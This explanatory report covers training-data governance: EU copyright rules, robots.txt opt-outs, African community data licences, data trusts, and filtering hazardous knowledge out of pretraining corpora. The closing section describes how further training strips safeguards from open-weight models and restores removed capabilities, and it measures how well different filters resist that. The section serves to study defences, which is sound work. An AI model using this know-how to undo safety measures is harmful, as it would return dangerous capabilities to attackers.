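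The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, explains how a developer can meet the requirement. Developers who sign it agree to use crawlers that follow robots.txt and to respect other widely adopted machine-readable signals. They also agree not to bypass paywalls, not to crawl websites that courts or public authorities have identified as persistent infringers, and to give rights-holders a contact for complaints. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, while Meta refused.

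The commitment on robots.txt covers crawlers that a developer uses or has someone else run on its behalf. Common Crawl runs its crawler for everybody, so a developer who downloads an old archive could argue that the commitment doesn't apply. The developer still has a general duty under the Act, but the code gives much less guidance on meeting it with data that others collected. Common Crawl isn't covered as a model developer because it doesn't sell or release models.

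Public-interest projects may also have more freedom than companies. The copyright directive has a separate exception for scientific research by research organisations and cultural institutions, and rights-holders can't opt out of it. In 2024 a court in Hamburg applied Germany's version of this exception to LAION, a nonprofit whose image datasets companies had used to train models. The exception covers the nonprofit that compiles the data but doesn't automatically cover a company that later trains on it.

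Enforcement is at an early stage. The Act's copyright duty took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could only begin to enforce it on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office is meant to check whether a developer has a proper policy, without examining the training data work by work, so a newspaper that thinks a company has copied its articles still has to sue.

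### How Apertus applied refusals to old crawls

Altemir Mariñas and colleagues indexed the training data of Apertus, a model whose developers went further than robots.txt requires. EPFL and ETH Zurich, Switzerland's two federal technology institutes, built it with the national supercomputing centre, relying on corpora derived from Common Crawl, with pages going back to 2013.

According to its 2025 technical report, the Apertus team checked websites' robots.txt files as they stood in January 2025. If a site refused AI crawlers by then, the team removed its pages from the older crawls as well. For example, a newspaper article that CCBot collected in 2016, years before any site could have refused GPTBot, was left out if the newspaper refused AI crawlers by January 2025.

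Applying opt-outs when a developer chooses training data does most of what publishers want from Common Crawl. The archive doesn't have to change, and researchers who study something else keep their copy. But a site that closed in 2018 can't opt out in 2025, and an opt-out doesn't cover copies of an article on other sites. This approach also misses owners who refused only in their terms of service.

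In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025), Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, from the same two institutes, tested the objection that honouring opt-outs makes a model worse. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on two versions of the data, one with every page and one without pages from sites that had opted out by January 2025. They called the difference in performance the data compliance gap. They also took models already trained on the compliant data and continued training them with some of the excluded material, to see whether adding it late would help.

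The gap was close to zero on general knowledge, but leaving out major publishers lowered performance in specialised fields such as biomedicine. This makes sense because a fact about the French Revolution appears on thousands of websites, while a finding about a rare disease may appear only in a few journals whose publishers all opt out.

The models were small, and a larger one might have learned more from the missing pages. Opt-outs have also become more common since January 2025. General-knowledge tests would probably miss some losses, such as weaker knowledge of recent local news.

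Even so, honoring opt-outs leaves far more training data than using only openly licensed text. Apertus was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, more than 30 times what Common Pile had after filtering. Apertus's standard is the easier of the two for developers to adopt, because their models would lose little general ability and they could keep using the same old crawls.

### Which websites disappear

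Fan and colleagues measured how much performance a model loses when its training data excludes websites that opt out of crawling. Opt-outs can also change the mix of the remaining data, because some kinds of website opt out much more often than others.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked which of 3,668 news outlets blocked OpenAI's GPTBot. Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news sources, had assessed each outlet for accuracy and political leaning.

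| Type of outlet | Share blocking GPTBot |
|---|---|
| High factual reporting | 55.4% |
| Mixed factual reporting | 8.4% |
| Low factual reporting | 3.7% |
| Politically neutral | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning | 4.1% |

The most reliable outlets were about 15 times as likely to opt out as the least reliable ones. This is probably because an outlet that pays reporters can hope to sell a licence, while one that mainly wants to spread a message gains when more models train on its text.

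These figures are for GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, and a site can block it while allowing Common Crawl's CCBot. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti have some evidence that the pattern extends to Common Crawl. They compared 15,200 websites by the politics of the Twitter users who shared them. Of the sites with a balanced audience, 18.5% blocked GPTBot, compared with about 7% of sites whose audience was strongly partisan in either direction. The results for CCBot were similar. In September 2022, before ChatGPT's release, both kinds of site blocked CCBot at nearly the same rate, about 3%.

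They also found that the share of FineWeb tokens from outlets with high factual reporting fell from 0.46% in the 2020 part to 0.26% in the 2025 part. Each part had more than 170 billion tokens, and at that size the drop is roughly from 780 million tokens to 440 million.

Blocking is a likely cause, but the comparison can't prove it. Common Crawl may have visited different sites in 2025, and more newspapers may have moved their articles behind effective paywalls. The share was also already tiny, and nobody has tested whether losing 0.2% of the text makes a model less accurate about the news.

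The figures for partisan websites are less consistent. In their results, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report that the share of FineWeb from sites with strongly partisan audiences rose from 27.7% to 31.0% between 2020 and 2025, a relative increase of 12%. In their discussion, they report increases of 54.6% for the left and 43.5% for the right, comparing the periods before and after 2023. Both sets of figures indicate a rise, but its size is uncertain.

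Educational text shows no such decline. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti scored samples of FineWeb with the classifier used to make FineWeb-Edu, and the share that passed rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterwards. Many educational sites have opted out, but the rest of the web apparently still supplies plenty of text that passes the classifier.

### Keeping quality without ignoring refusals

Consent and quality conflict, mostly over text that is expensive to produce and hard to replace, such as news reporting and medical research. Developers can adjust the balance of sources without overriding anyone's refusal. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti suggest measuring which sites allow crawling and adjusting how often to train on each kind. In their FineWeb example, using each remaining page from a highly factual outlet about 1.8 times would restore those outlets to their 2020 share. A developer could also include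 fewer pages from unreliable sites, since an owner who permits training has no right to insist on it.

Both methods need someone to decide which outlets are reliable, and a public body that did this would face accusations of political bias. Neither method can supply the missing articles. If every newspaper in a city opts out, training the model on more national news won't teach it what happened there.

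Licensing can give a company access to news sites that block other crawlers, if it pays. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that The Wall Street Journal, The Washington Post, Bild and Le Monde, among others, allowed OpenAI's crawlers while blocking its competitors, which they attribute to licensing agreements. Companies with money therefore get good reporting that public datasets don't. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, introduced a service that lets them charge crawlers for each page, and it listed Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, among those covered. At a tenth of a cent per page, Common Crawl's November 2026 crawl would have cost $2.2 million, one and a half times its entire 2024 revenue.

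The IAB Tech Lab, an advertising industry body, is developing another scheme, which would let publishers give AI developers access to content under agreed conditions. Press Gazette reported that Google, Microsoft and Meta had joined talks on it, but that OpenAI and Anthropic had not responded.

A public project might get better terms than a company by asking. Le Monde, which is now on Common Crawl's opt-out registry, gave BigScience permission to use its text. However, permission to train on text doesn't necessarily include permission to publish it, as with the German newspaper archive that the Soofi S consortium licensed.

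## Consent by agreement: Masakhane, community licences and data trusts

Under an opt-out, rights-holders have to find out who is copying their work and tell them to stop. Under a negotiated agreement, the developer has to ask first, and the people who supply the data can set conditions before agreeing. These agreements matter most for languages with little text online, because a developer who needs Dholuo or isiXhosa can't get much of either from a web crawl.

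### Masakhane and the JW300 corpus

Masakhane, the community of African-language researchers, started with machine translation. *A Survey of Text and Speech Resources for Hausa and Fongbe* (2026) credits it with a participatory approach covering more than 30 languages, in which scattered contributors, many with no formal training in AI, created and annotated parallel text (the same sentences in two languages). Translators could supply sentences, and native speakers could also help evaluate models by judging their output.

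Taking part in Masakhane didn't give participants rights over text that someone else owned. Its early models learned largely from JW300, a collection of religious texts in more than 300 languages from the Jehovah's Witnesses' website. The same passages appeared in each language, so software could match them sentence by sentence. Many African languages had no other collection of that size.

Masakhane asked the Jehovah's Witnesses for permission to use the texts, and they refused. *Pan-African Masakhane Initiative hindered by gatekeeping* (Cashdan, 2025) presents this as copyright obstructing research for the public benefit. According to *Open but Incompatible* (van Gassen, 2026), OPUS, a large public library of parallel text, then removed the JW300 corpus after a legal audit confirmed that it broke the website's terms.

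The Jehovah's Witnesses were using the same right that African communities now want over their own languages, though it is easy to sympathise with the researchers. Consent is meaningful only if owners can refuse for reasons that researchers find unconvincing.

More often, requests for consent get no reply. *AI4D – African Language Program* (2021) reports that its dataset builders obtained consent for the articles they collected, but that most authors and organisations publishing in African languages had little or no online presence, which made them hard to reach.

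Other data stays private because its creators dislike the available licences. *The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) mentions a project that produced more than 5,000 sentences in Oshindonga, a Namibian dialect, with English translations. The project's creators couldn't release them because they found no African-centred licence that would benefit the people who did the work.

Masakhane itself has mostly used ordinary open licences. *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets* (Okorie and Omino, 2025) lists four of its projects. Three used CC BY, which requires only credit, and the fourth used CC BY-SA, which also requires anyone who shares a modified version to do so on the same terms. Under either licence, a company can build a commercial product from the data without paying anyone.

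Okorie says that funders of African datasets typically require release under CC0, which waives all rights, so users don't have to give credit. The Masakhane African Languages Hub takes money from governments, the Gates Foundation and Google's philanthropic arm, so it may have to persuade its own funders to accept negotiated terms before it can persuade anyone else. According to Research ICT Africa, the Hub already tries to encourage funders to provide long-term support for African-owned infrastructure.

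### What Masakhane recommends

In 2026 Masakhane published a *Playbook* for people who build datasets. It includes a consent form template to complete before data collection begins. The form covers how the project will use and store the data and what rights contributors have. The *Playbook* also explains how to adapt the form for people who can't read well or would rather consent aloud. It advises project leaders not to rely on machine translation for the form, which is sensible for languages that machines translate badly.

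Other templates cover matters that dataset builders often leave vague. A contributor agreement sets out pay, credit, intellectual property and how either side can end the agreement. A record of ownership lists any third party with rights in the source material. Another template is a plan for who will look after the data once the grant runs out, a problem that BigScience never solved.

The safety advice is looser. Masakhane recommends removing personal information, restricting sensitive data to authorised users and documenting possible harms, but it lets each project decide how to treat toxic text, depending on its goals. This is reasonable, because a team building a hate-speech detector needs hate speech to train it on. However, two projects could both follow the *Playbook* and make opposite decisions about the same text, and no project is obliged to follow it.

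### The NOODL licence

The Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence (NOODL) is an attempt to put conditions on companies without closing a dataset to everyone. According to CIPIT's *NOODL*, Chijioke Okorie of the University of Pretoria and Melissa Omino of Strathmore University in Kenya led its development and launched it in Senegal in September 2024.

Okorie and Omino use a story drawn from conversations with African researchers to explain the problem. Four friends and their collaborators spend months annotating text in 20 languages, and their funder releases it under CC0. A global technology company uses the data to build a translation tool, then charges more than local schools and start-ups can afford. The licence gives everyone the same rights, but only the company has the computers and staff to take full advantage of them. Creative Commons' *CC Licenses, Data Governance, and the African Context*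 (2026) reports the same concern, that its licences can worsen existing imbalances of power.

NOODL therefore sets different terms for different users. CIPIT's *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*, a summary from the research centre that Omino directs, describes the main clauses:

- Users in developing countries may use, change and share the dataset for free. They must credit its contributors, release modified versions under the same or a similar licence, and check where recipients are before sending the data outside the developing world.
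- Users in other countries have similar duties and must also pay the dataset's providers, or give them some other benefit, before using it.
- A user who breaks the terms loses the licence automatically but can get it back by correcting the breach within 30 days.
- If a country stops counting as developing, its users have five years to comply with the stricter terms.

The NOODL licence counts a country as "developing" if the World Bank doesn't classify it as high-income. Tarkowski (2026), in *NOODL. An experiment in equitable data licensing*, points out that this definition exempted China, so a large AI company there would owe no more than a student in Nairobi. This is a serious flaw in a licence meant to correct for unequal resources.

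The rules on commercial use are also confusing. Okorie and Omino write that users in developing countries who want to sell something based on the data must sell it outside the developing world, so that they don't charge their own communities. Tarkowski finds no general restriction on commercial use in the licence's text. A Kenyan start-up that wanted to sell a Dholuo dictation app in Kenya would need to ask a lawyer whether it could, even though the licence exists partly to help such companies.

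NOODL doesn't specify the benefit, which could be money, access to computers, training, or a share in the work of building the product. Omino argued at a United Nations forum that outsiders shouldn't assume communities want royalties (IGF, *New Data Governance Models for African NLP Ecosystems*, 2025). In her discussions, people had often preferred something lasting that everyone could use. Letting each community choose respects those differences, but a foreign developer can't know what it must give in return for the data until the negotiation is over.

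### The first NOODL dataset

By April 2026 only one dataset used NOODL. Mozilla Data Collective's *DhoNam* (2025) describes 51 hours of speech in Dholuo, a language of 4 to 5 million people in Kenya and Tanzania. Researchers at Maseno University recorded 59 adults reading sentences aloud on their phones. The speakers were told how the project would use the recordings and which licence it would release them under. Community representatives helped to choose that licence.

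That is much fuller consent than anyone gives to web crawling. Still, 59 speakers and a group of representatives can't consent on behalf of several million people. Omino separates the "language community", which has preserved the language, from the "data community", which builds the dataset. She wants the wider community consulted before individuals sign anything. This may be impractical for a whole language, and the Carnegie Endowment (2024) warns that communities involved in African language data often have conflicting interests.

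DhoNam's own page also weakens or contradicts its terms in several places:

- NOODL requires users in rich countries to provide a benefit before they use the data. The page only says that they "are encouraged" to form partnerships that help the community.
- NOODL allows sharing under the same licence, but the page forbids users to re-share the dataset.
- The page bans cloning the speakers' voices, or training models to imitate them, yet it lists text-to-speech training among the intended uses. A text-to-speech model learns to sound like the people in its training data unless its developers take steps to prevent that.

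These are probably drafting mistakes in a first attempt. But a company accused of breaking the licence could point to the word "encouraged" and argue that it owed nothing.

### Esethu and ten hours of isiXhosa

Lelapa AI, the South African company that had suggested NOODL should distinguish Africa from everywhere else, also helped write the Esethu licence, which Rajab and colleagues describe. Anyone in the world may use the data for research and other non-commercial purposes under CC BY-NC-SA, a standard licence that requires users to give credit and to share modified versions on the same terms. Commercial users need a separate agreement and must pay a fee, which the licence waives for African businesses.

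A business counts as African if it has its registration and headquarters in an African country, or if it operates elsewhere but its largest shareholding is African. The differences from NOODL are easiest to see with particular users:

| User | NOODL | Esethu |
|---|---|---|
| University in Nairobi, for research | Free | Free |
| University in Berlin, for research | Must provide a benefit | Free |
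| Start-up in Nairobi, for a product | Free, but limits on sales are unclear | Must apply; no fee |
| Company in California, for a product | Must provide a benefit | Must apply and pay a fee |
| Company in Shenzhen, for a product | Same terms as Nairobi | Must apply and pay a fee |

Esethu is clearer about who pays, and it doesn't charge foreign universities, which rarely have money to spare for licences. It is also stricter about how the income is used. Its commercial agreement requires all proceeds to go towards producing more data in isiXhosa or, if the parties agree, another African language. Speakers benefit through paid recording work and better technology in their language. The project paid those who have already made recordings for their time, but they don't receive royalties.

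The first dataset under the licence contains 10 hours of isiXhosa, a South African language with about 8 million native speakers. Four men and four women read articles from a government magazine. To test whether such a small dataset was useful, Rajab and colleagues used it to adapt a speech-recognition model from Meta that already covered isiXhosa. They measured the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) ÷ N

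Here S is the number of words the model got wrong, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words in the correct transcript. The error rate fell from 35.6% to 31.0% at best. This is a respectable improvement for so little training data, which contained less than eight hours of speech from only four of the eight speakers. But the test used 40 minutes of speech from two people. At the dataset's average reading speed, that is about 2,600 words, so the improvement amounts to roughly 120 fewer errors. Testing on two other speakers might have given a noticeably different result.

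The financial plan is less convincing. Rajab and colleagues project that reinvested fees could expand the dataset from 10 hours to 893 in a year. They assume that monthly revenue starts at 1% of the dataset's original cost and grows by 20% each quarter. That comes to about 16% of the original cost over twelve months, enough for less than two extra hours at the same cost per hour. The projection must depend on something else, such as many customers paying at once or much cheaper recording.

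### Open licences that don't fit together

Each new licence makes datasets harder to combine, which was already a problem with the standard licences. Van Gassen checked the licences of more than 20 families of African-language corpora and found that people rarely apply the compatibility rules. Data under two common licences, CC BY-SA and CC BY-NC, can't be combined in a single published dataset.

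Suppose one team has 10,000 Zarma sentences under CC BY-SA and another has 10,000 under CC BY-NC. A researcher wants to merge them, correct the spelling and publish the result. CC BY-SA requires the researcher to release the merged version under the same licence, which allows commercial use, but CC BY-NC forbids commercial use of the second team's sentences. No single licence can satisfy both, even though both teams wanted to share their work. The researcher could publish the two halves separately, each under its own licence, or ask one team for an exception.

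Van Gassen argues that a "no derivatives" licence condition rules out splitting text into tokens and annotating it, which are among the first things a language researcher does. The current Creative Commons version of this condition allows people to make such changes privately but not to publish the result.

Some licence labels are misleading. Van Gassen found that one corpus, Tanzil, is labelled CC BY but has a "no derivatives" clause in its terms. Google's *Introducing WAXAL* presents a large collection of African speech as openly licensed, with local partners keeping ownership of what they collected. Van Gassen found that the CC BY claim conflicts with the collection's description on Hugging Face. For a corpus of Congolese radio, 402 of the 405 source addresses no longer work, so the original terms would be hard to check.

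NOODL and Esethu add to the fragmentation. A developer can't merge data from either into a CC BY-SA corpus, because CC BY-SA doesn't allow extra limits on who may use the result or for what. Okorie and Omino admit that another licence could confuse people and want tools that check whether licences are compatible. Such tools would help, but they can only detect conflicts. Someone still has to negotiate an exception, and most small datasets have nobody with the time or authority to do it.

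### What a data trust is

A data trust could supply someone to enforce a community licence. Tarkowski thinks the NOODL licence needs a trusted institution to manage access and make sure users keep to the terms. BigScience's proposed Data Stewardship Organization would have coordinated a network with similar aims.

In English law, a trust begins when someone, the settlor, transfers property to trustees. The trustees become its legal owners but must manage it for other people, the beneficiaries, under terms the settlor sets. They owe the beneficiaries a fiduciary duty, which means putting the beneficiaries' interests ahead of their own, avoiding conflicts of interest and making no unauthorised profit. The settlor can also be a beneficiary.

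Suppose 500 Dholuo speakers transfer their rights in a set of recordings to three trustees. The trust deed allows uses in health and education and bans voice cloning. A company offers one of the trustees a well-paid job in exchange for a cheap licence. If the trustee agrees, the speakers can sue for breach of duty, and a court can make the trustee give up any profit. Under an ordinary licence, they would have to show that the company broke its terms, which it might not have done.

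Data trusts face a legal difficulty because a trust needs property, and data may not be property. If you take my bicycle, I no longer have it, but you can copy my recording without depriving me of it. English courts have been reluctant to treat pure information as property. A 2025 Act makes it easier for them to recognise some digital assets as property, but it was mainly a response to assets such as crypto-tokens, which only one person can control at a time.

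Rights over data are easier to put in a trust than the data itself. Trustees can hold copyright and some of a performer's rights in a recording, because these are property. This is why the University of Cambridge describes data trusts as pooling legal rights. Rights under privacy law, such as the right to have personal information deleted, are harder to put in a trust, because they belong to the individual and it is unclear how far anyone can transfer them to a trustee.

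People often use "data trust" loosely for arrangements that work quite differently:

| Arrangement | Who decides on access | What contributors can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The parties to it | The promises they were given, against the party that made them |
| Cooperative | The members, usually with one vote each | Their rights as members, including the vote |
| Trust | The trustees, within the terms of the deed | The trustees' duty to act in their interests |
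| Marketplace | Each data provider, within the platform's rules | Usually little, unless they are providers themselves |

A cooperative gives contributors more control than a trust because they can vote out the people in charge. But that control depends on members voting, whereas trustees must look after the interests of all contributors, including those who have forgotten that they contributed. For several hundred speakers in rural Kenya, many without reliable internet access, the trustees' duty might be more useful than a vote.

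### The pilots

In 2019 the Open Data Institute ran three pilots to test whether data trusts could help organisations share data on wildlife, food waste and services in Greenwich. Pinsent Masons, a law firm that worked on two of them, reported that the institute found "huge demand" for data trusts around the world. But the institute concluded that UK trust law was "inappropriate" for them and recommended looking for a suitable corporate structure instead. It had in mind an independent body with binding duties, which needn't be a trust in the legal sense.

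The pilots give some idea of why data sharing stalls even when everyone involved supports it. Companies worry about competition law and about losing control of valuable information, and data protection law limits what they can pass on. The legal report found that each trust needed its own structure and rules, so each new one would mean paying lawyers again. The institute asked for template agreements and guidance on business models, and its chief executive wanted more funding to move pilots such as the wildlife one to the next phase. The pilots produced mainly recommendations rather than working institutions, though none of this shows that data trusts can't work.

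The Serpentine gallery's trust for 15 choirs got further with a simpler case. The artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst recorded the choirs and trained AI models on their singing for an exhibition in 2024. The gallery treated the trust that governs the recordings as an experiment. It is a good model for a few hundred singers but not for a web crawl, because the organisers knew every choir, made new recordings for the purpose and dealt with performers' rights that the law already recognises.

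### Mozilla Data Collective

Mozilla Data Collective, which hosts DhoNam, built a marketplace. It launched in November 2025 with a $10 million commitment from the Mozilla Foundation and had hundreds of datasets in more than 300 languages by June 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mozilla Data Collective seeks to build AI's data economy around trust* (2026). Its chief executive, E.M. Lewis-Jong, calls it a "mission-locked British social enterprise", meaning its governing rules require it to give communities control over their data.

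Providers decide whether to release their data openly, limit it to research, restrict it to certain countries or charge for it, and they can approve access requests one by one. If they charge, they keep the whole fee, and the person downloading the data pays the platform separately. As of June, the platform did not yet have the system for setting prices and paying contributors that would let communities earn money.

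The platform's legal duties are much lighter than a trustee's. Under Mozilla Data Collective's *Terms of Service* (2025) for providers, each licence is an agreement between the provider and the user, and the provider is responsible for enforcing it. The platform may monitor users but doesn't have to. Providers who let the platform host a dataset also grant it exclusive hosting rights unless they opt out. Relying on an opt-out is slightly awkward for a platform that promotes consent, although providers at least see the terms before uploading anything.

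### Whether negotiated data is too small to matter

The obvious objection to all these arrangements is that they cover so little data that a developer could refuse every community licence in Africa without making its model's English worse. Ten hours of isiXhosa come to about 39,000 words, while Olmo 3 was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) finds that African languages make up less than 0.5% even of FineWeb2, a multilingual web dataset. That is fewer than 23 million documents in total, compared with 605 million in Russian.

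This objection is correct for English and for general safety. A condition on Dholuo recordings can't stop a model from learning about chemical weapons from English web pages.

A community can supply a much larger share of the text in its own language than of a model's whole pretraining dataset. *The African Languages Lab* (2025) counts about 109 million tokens of text in Bambara, a major language of Mali. That would be less than 0.002% of Olmo 3's pretraining data. If a community added 50 million tokens, it would control nearly a third of the Bambara text, and probably a larger share of the good text. A small dataset can also matter more after pretraining, as Rajab and colleagues found when they adapted Meta's model with less than eight hours of speech.

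A language can be short of text but not of recorded speech, or the reverse. Luganda, a Ugandan language, has only about 121 million tokens of text in the same count but more than 1,700 hours of audio. A community might therefore have little bargaining power over one and plenty over the other.

A large share isn't enough, however, if developers can get a substitute for free. DhoNam's 51 hours are on the same platform as Mozilla Data Collective's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 23.0*, which offers 120 hours of Dholuo under CC0. Contributors have checked only 30 of those hours, so DhoNam may be the better dataset. But a company that didn't want to negotiate could use the free recordings, and Google's WAXAL also includes Dholuo. Volunteers who recorded for Common Voice under CC0 have unintentionally weakened the bargaining position of those who later chose NOODL.

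Communities have the strongest bargaining position when they hold data that nobody else has, such as recordings of a rare dialect or conversations between patients and nurses. Some of this data matters for safety. One Masakhane project, NaijaNLP, produced a lexicon of hate speech in Nigerian languages, which a company could use to detect abuse that its English filters miss. The project released the lexicon under CC BY, so the company would only have to credit its creators. That may well be the right choice if the aim is to make models safer for Nigerians, because charging for the lexicon could discourage the developers who most need it.

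### Who enforces a safety condition

DhoNam's bans on cloning voices and identifying speakers are safety conditions. They protect people from fraud and harassment, and they are more specific than anything in Common Crawl's archive, but they are hard to enforce. If a developer downloaded the recordings, trained a voice model and offered it through an app, the researchers at Maseno would have to come across the app, recognise a speaker's voice, prove where it came from and sue, possibly in another country.

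Okorie and Omino acknowledge that once a dataset is public, its owners may be unable to trace people who break the licence, let alone take action against them. They suggest that governments set and enforce a standard for how AI developers use other people's data. Neither they nor Tarkowski reports a case in which anyone has enforced NOODL, which is unsurprising because the first dataset under the licence came out in December 2025.

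Mozilla Data Collective has more practical power because it controls the downloads. Its *Terms of Service* (2025) forbid users to identify contributors or host copies elsewhere without permission. The platform can suspend anyone who breaks these terms or a dataset's licence, and the user may then have to delete the data. A suspended user who keeps a copy can still train on it, but a company with a reputation to protect might not take the risk.

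The platform can do more before a dataset is published. Its terms ban toxic, hateful and harmful material unless it approves an exception, and SiliconANGLE reports that the platform reviews every dataset and provider before accepting them. This is the closest any of these organisations comes to setting a safety rule and applying it itself. The reported rejections concern copyright, though, and there is no public count of datasets rejected as dangerous. The rule also covers only uploads to one platform, so a rejected provider can publish the same files elsewhere.

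JW300 is still the clearest case of enforcement here. The Jehovah's Witnesses had undisputed rights, a legal department and an easily recognised corpus, and OPUS took the corpus down. Most communities that want to stop someone cloning a voice have none of these advantages.

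## Filtering out dangerous knowledge

Filtering dangerous text out of a corpus limits what a model learns, so it needs no enforcement afterwards, unlike a licence that bans voice cloning, which only works if somebody enforces it. This matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and retrain. Their developers can't recall copies or watch how people use them, and others can usually strip out safety training with little effort.

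Researchers therefore measure tamper resistance, which is how much further training it takes to restore a capability that a developer removed. For safeguards added after pretraining, the answer has typically been several hundred steps or fewer. (A step is one round of adjustments to the model's parameters.)

### A biology filter for a public corpus

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether filtering could do better. The researchers, from EleutherAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), started with DCLM, a public corpus derived from Common Crawl.

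The researchers used a public test called WMDP-Bio as a proxy for real weapons knowledge. Its multiple-choice questions cover subjects such as virology and genetic engineering. Experts chose questions that are related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves.

The full filter has two stages:

1. **A keyword list.** A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on the proxy subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the corpus, stayed in without further checks.
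2. **A classifier.** A small model, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, read the flagged documents and separated the dangerous subject from ordinary biology.

The classifier used about 0.83% as much computing power as training the language model, and the filtering run took a day and a half on 80 processors.

The strong filter is the simpler version because it skips the classifier and deletes every document the keyword list flags. It removed 8.42% of documents in pretraining and 9.36% in the final stage of training, which used more selected text. A weaker version used the classifier only in the final stage and removed 4.96% of documents there, so the classifier spared nearly half of the documents the keyword list had flagged.

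O'Brien and colleagues then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without the filters, on 550 billion tokens each.

Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the test's original four-option questions, so the team dropped questions that models could guess without reading them. In a harder format, which scores each possible answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. On tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered model.

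Next, the researchers trained the models further on text about the proxy subject, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. One of those safeguards was circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its own processing of a subject. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working when the team trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, but the filtered models were unaffected. This is useful because companies often retrain open-weight models for harmless reasons.

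O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 training steps isn't much computing for a determined attacker, but they think finding good text to train on may be harder. The WMDP tests and datasets, which cover more than biology, cost over $200,000 to make. Documents with real weapons knowledge should be harder to get, though nobody has measured how much harder.

### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can still use dangerous knowledge that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer only with the abstract of a particular biology paper. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models did well. A model connected to a search engine could therefore look up much of what the filter had removed.

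O'Brien and colleagues reply, correctly, that a person with the same search engine could read the paper without the model's help, but a model might also explain the paper to someone who couldn't follow it. Adding circuit breaking made the filtered models worse at using the abstracts, so filtering and circuit breaking work better together. No combination withstood every attack in the study, however.

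The experiment also favoured the filter, because its keywords came from the same collection of documents as the text for the further training, so it fitted the test unusually well. A developer worried about real weapons would have to decide what the dangerous subject includes, a problem that O'Brien and colleagues deliberately set aside. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that missing information may not fully explain the filter's success.

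The team also rewrote the dangerous documents with errors and added them to the training data, hoping that teaching a model false biology would protect it further. This brought no clear benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology test.

### Filtering words within a document

Deleting whole documents also removes a lot of harmless text. One page in FineWeb-Edu is about growing vegetables in water and mentions *E. coli* and salmonella in passing. A document filter aimed at medicine must keep or delete the whole page. Rathi and Radford (2026) instead filtered individual tokens in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, which would keep the parts about farming.

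They did this in two ways. In the milder one, the model still read the medical words but wasn't trained to predict them. In the stricter one, they also replaced the words with a blank marker, so the model never saw them.

Rathi and Radford used medicine as a proxy for dangerous knowledge because their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities. They tried to preserve the neighbouring subject, biology. To label single words, they took an existing Google model and found about 600 internal features that respond to medical text. They used these features to label the words in a sample of documents, then trained a much smaller classifier to label the rest.

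The headline result is a 7,000-fold compute slowdown for the largest model. The calculation is:

slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model ÷ compute an unfiltered model needs for the same loss on medical text

The filtered model was about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When whole documents were filtered, the equivalent figure was about one-thirtieth.

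These slowdowns correspond to much smaller differences in loss, because loss falls slowly as computing power grows. If each doubling of computing power lowers a model's loss by 3.4%, a 7,000-fold slowdown means a loss about 56% higher, and a 30-fold slowdown means a loss about 19% higher. The difference was still large enough to matter in practice. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one answered a question about bone cysts by calling them "a type of bacteria".

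The slowdown measures how little medicine the model learned. To measure tamper resistance separately, Rathi and Radford trained their models further on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered model. At the largest size, the stricter form of token filtering took about 13 times as much text to undo as RMU, a method for removing knowledge after pretraining, and document filtering took 1.5 times as much. By this measure, token filtering was about nine times as resistant as document filtering, whereas their slowdowns differed by a factor of more than 200.

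### Whether a model must know what it refuses

Some researchers object that a model needs to know about a dangerous subject to refuse the right questions. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) makes this argument and proposes putting a marker before hazardous sentences so the model learns both the knowledge and when to withhold it. In its tests, models refused more precisely when they retained more knowledge of the hazardous subject.

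Rathi and Radford's results only partly support this. They trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The model with the stricter token filter refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing many more ordinary questions. The document-filtered model, however, refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

Rathi and Radford suggest that a model can easily distinguish subjects it was trained on from subjects it wasn't. But the filtered models were poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so a developer who wanted to allow one and forbid the other would have trouble. Marking could well be better than filtering for a chatbot that a company runs on its own computers. In an open-weight model, however, marking leaves the knowledge available to anyone who can remove the refusals.

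### Adding suppression to filtering

Filtering controls what a model reads but gives it no incentive to perform badly on the missing subject. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) adds that incentive. Glarou and Jaggi work at EPFL, the Swiss institute that helped build Apertus. They too used medicine as the proxy and FineWeb-Edu as the corpus.

Glarou and Jaggi first removed the documents with the most medical content, which made up 20% of the corpus's tokens, and trained on the rest as usual. After every 50 ordinary training steps, which lower the model's loss, DETER takes one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, raising the loss on medical text. The researchers then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed to predict such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data.

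| Parameters | Document filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.17 million | 0.16 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.18 million | 0.47 million |
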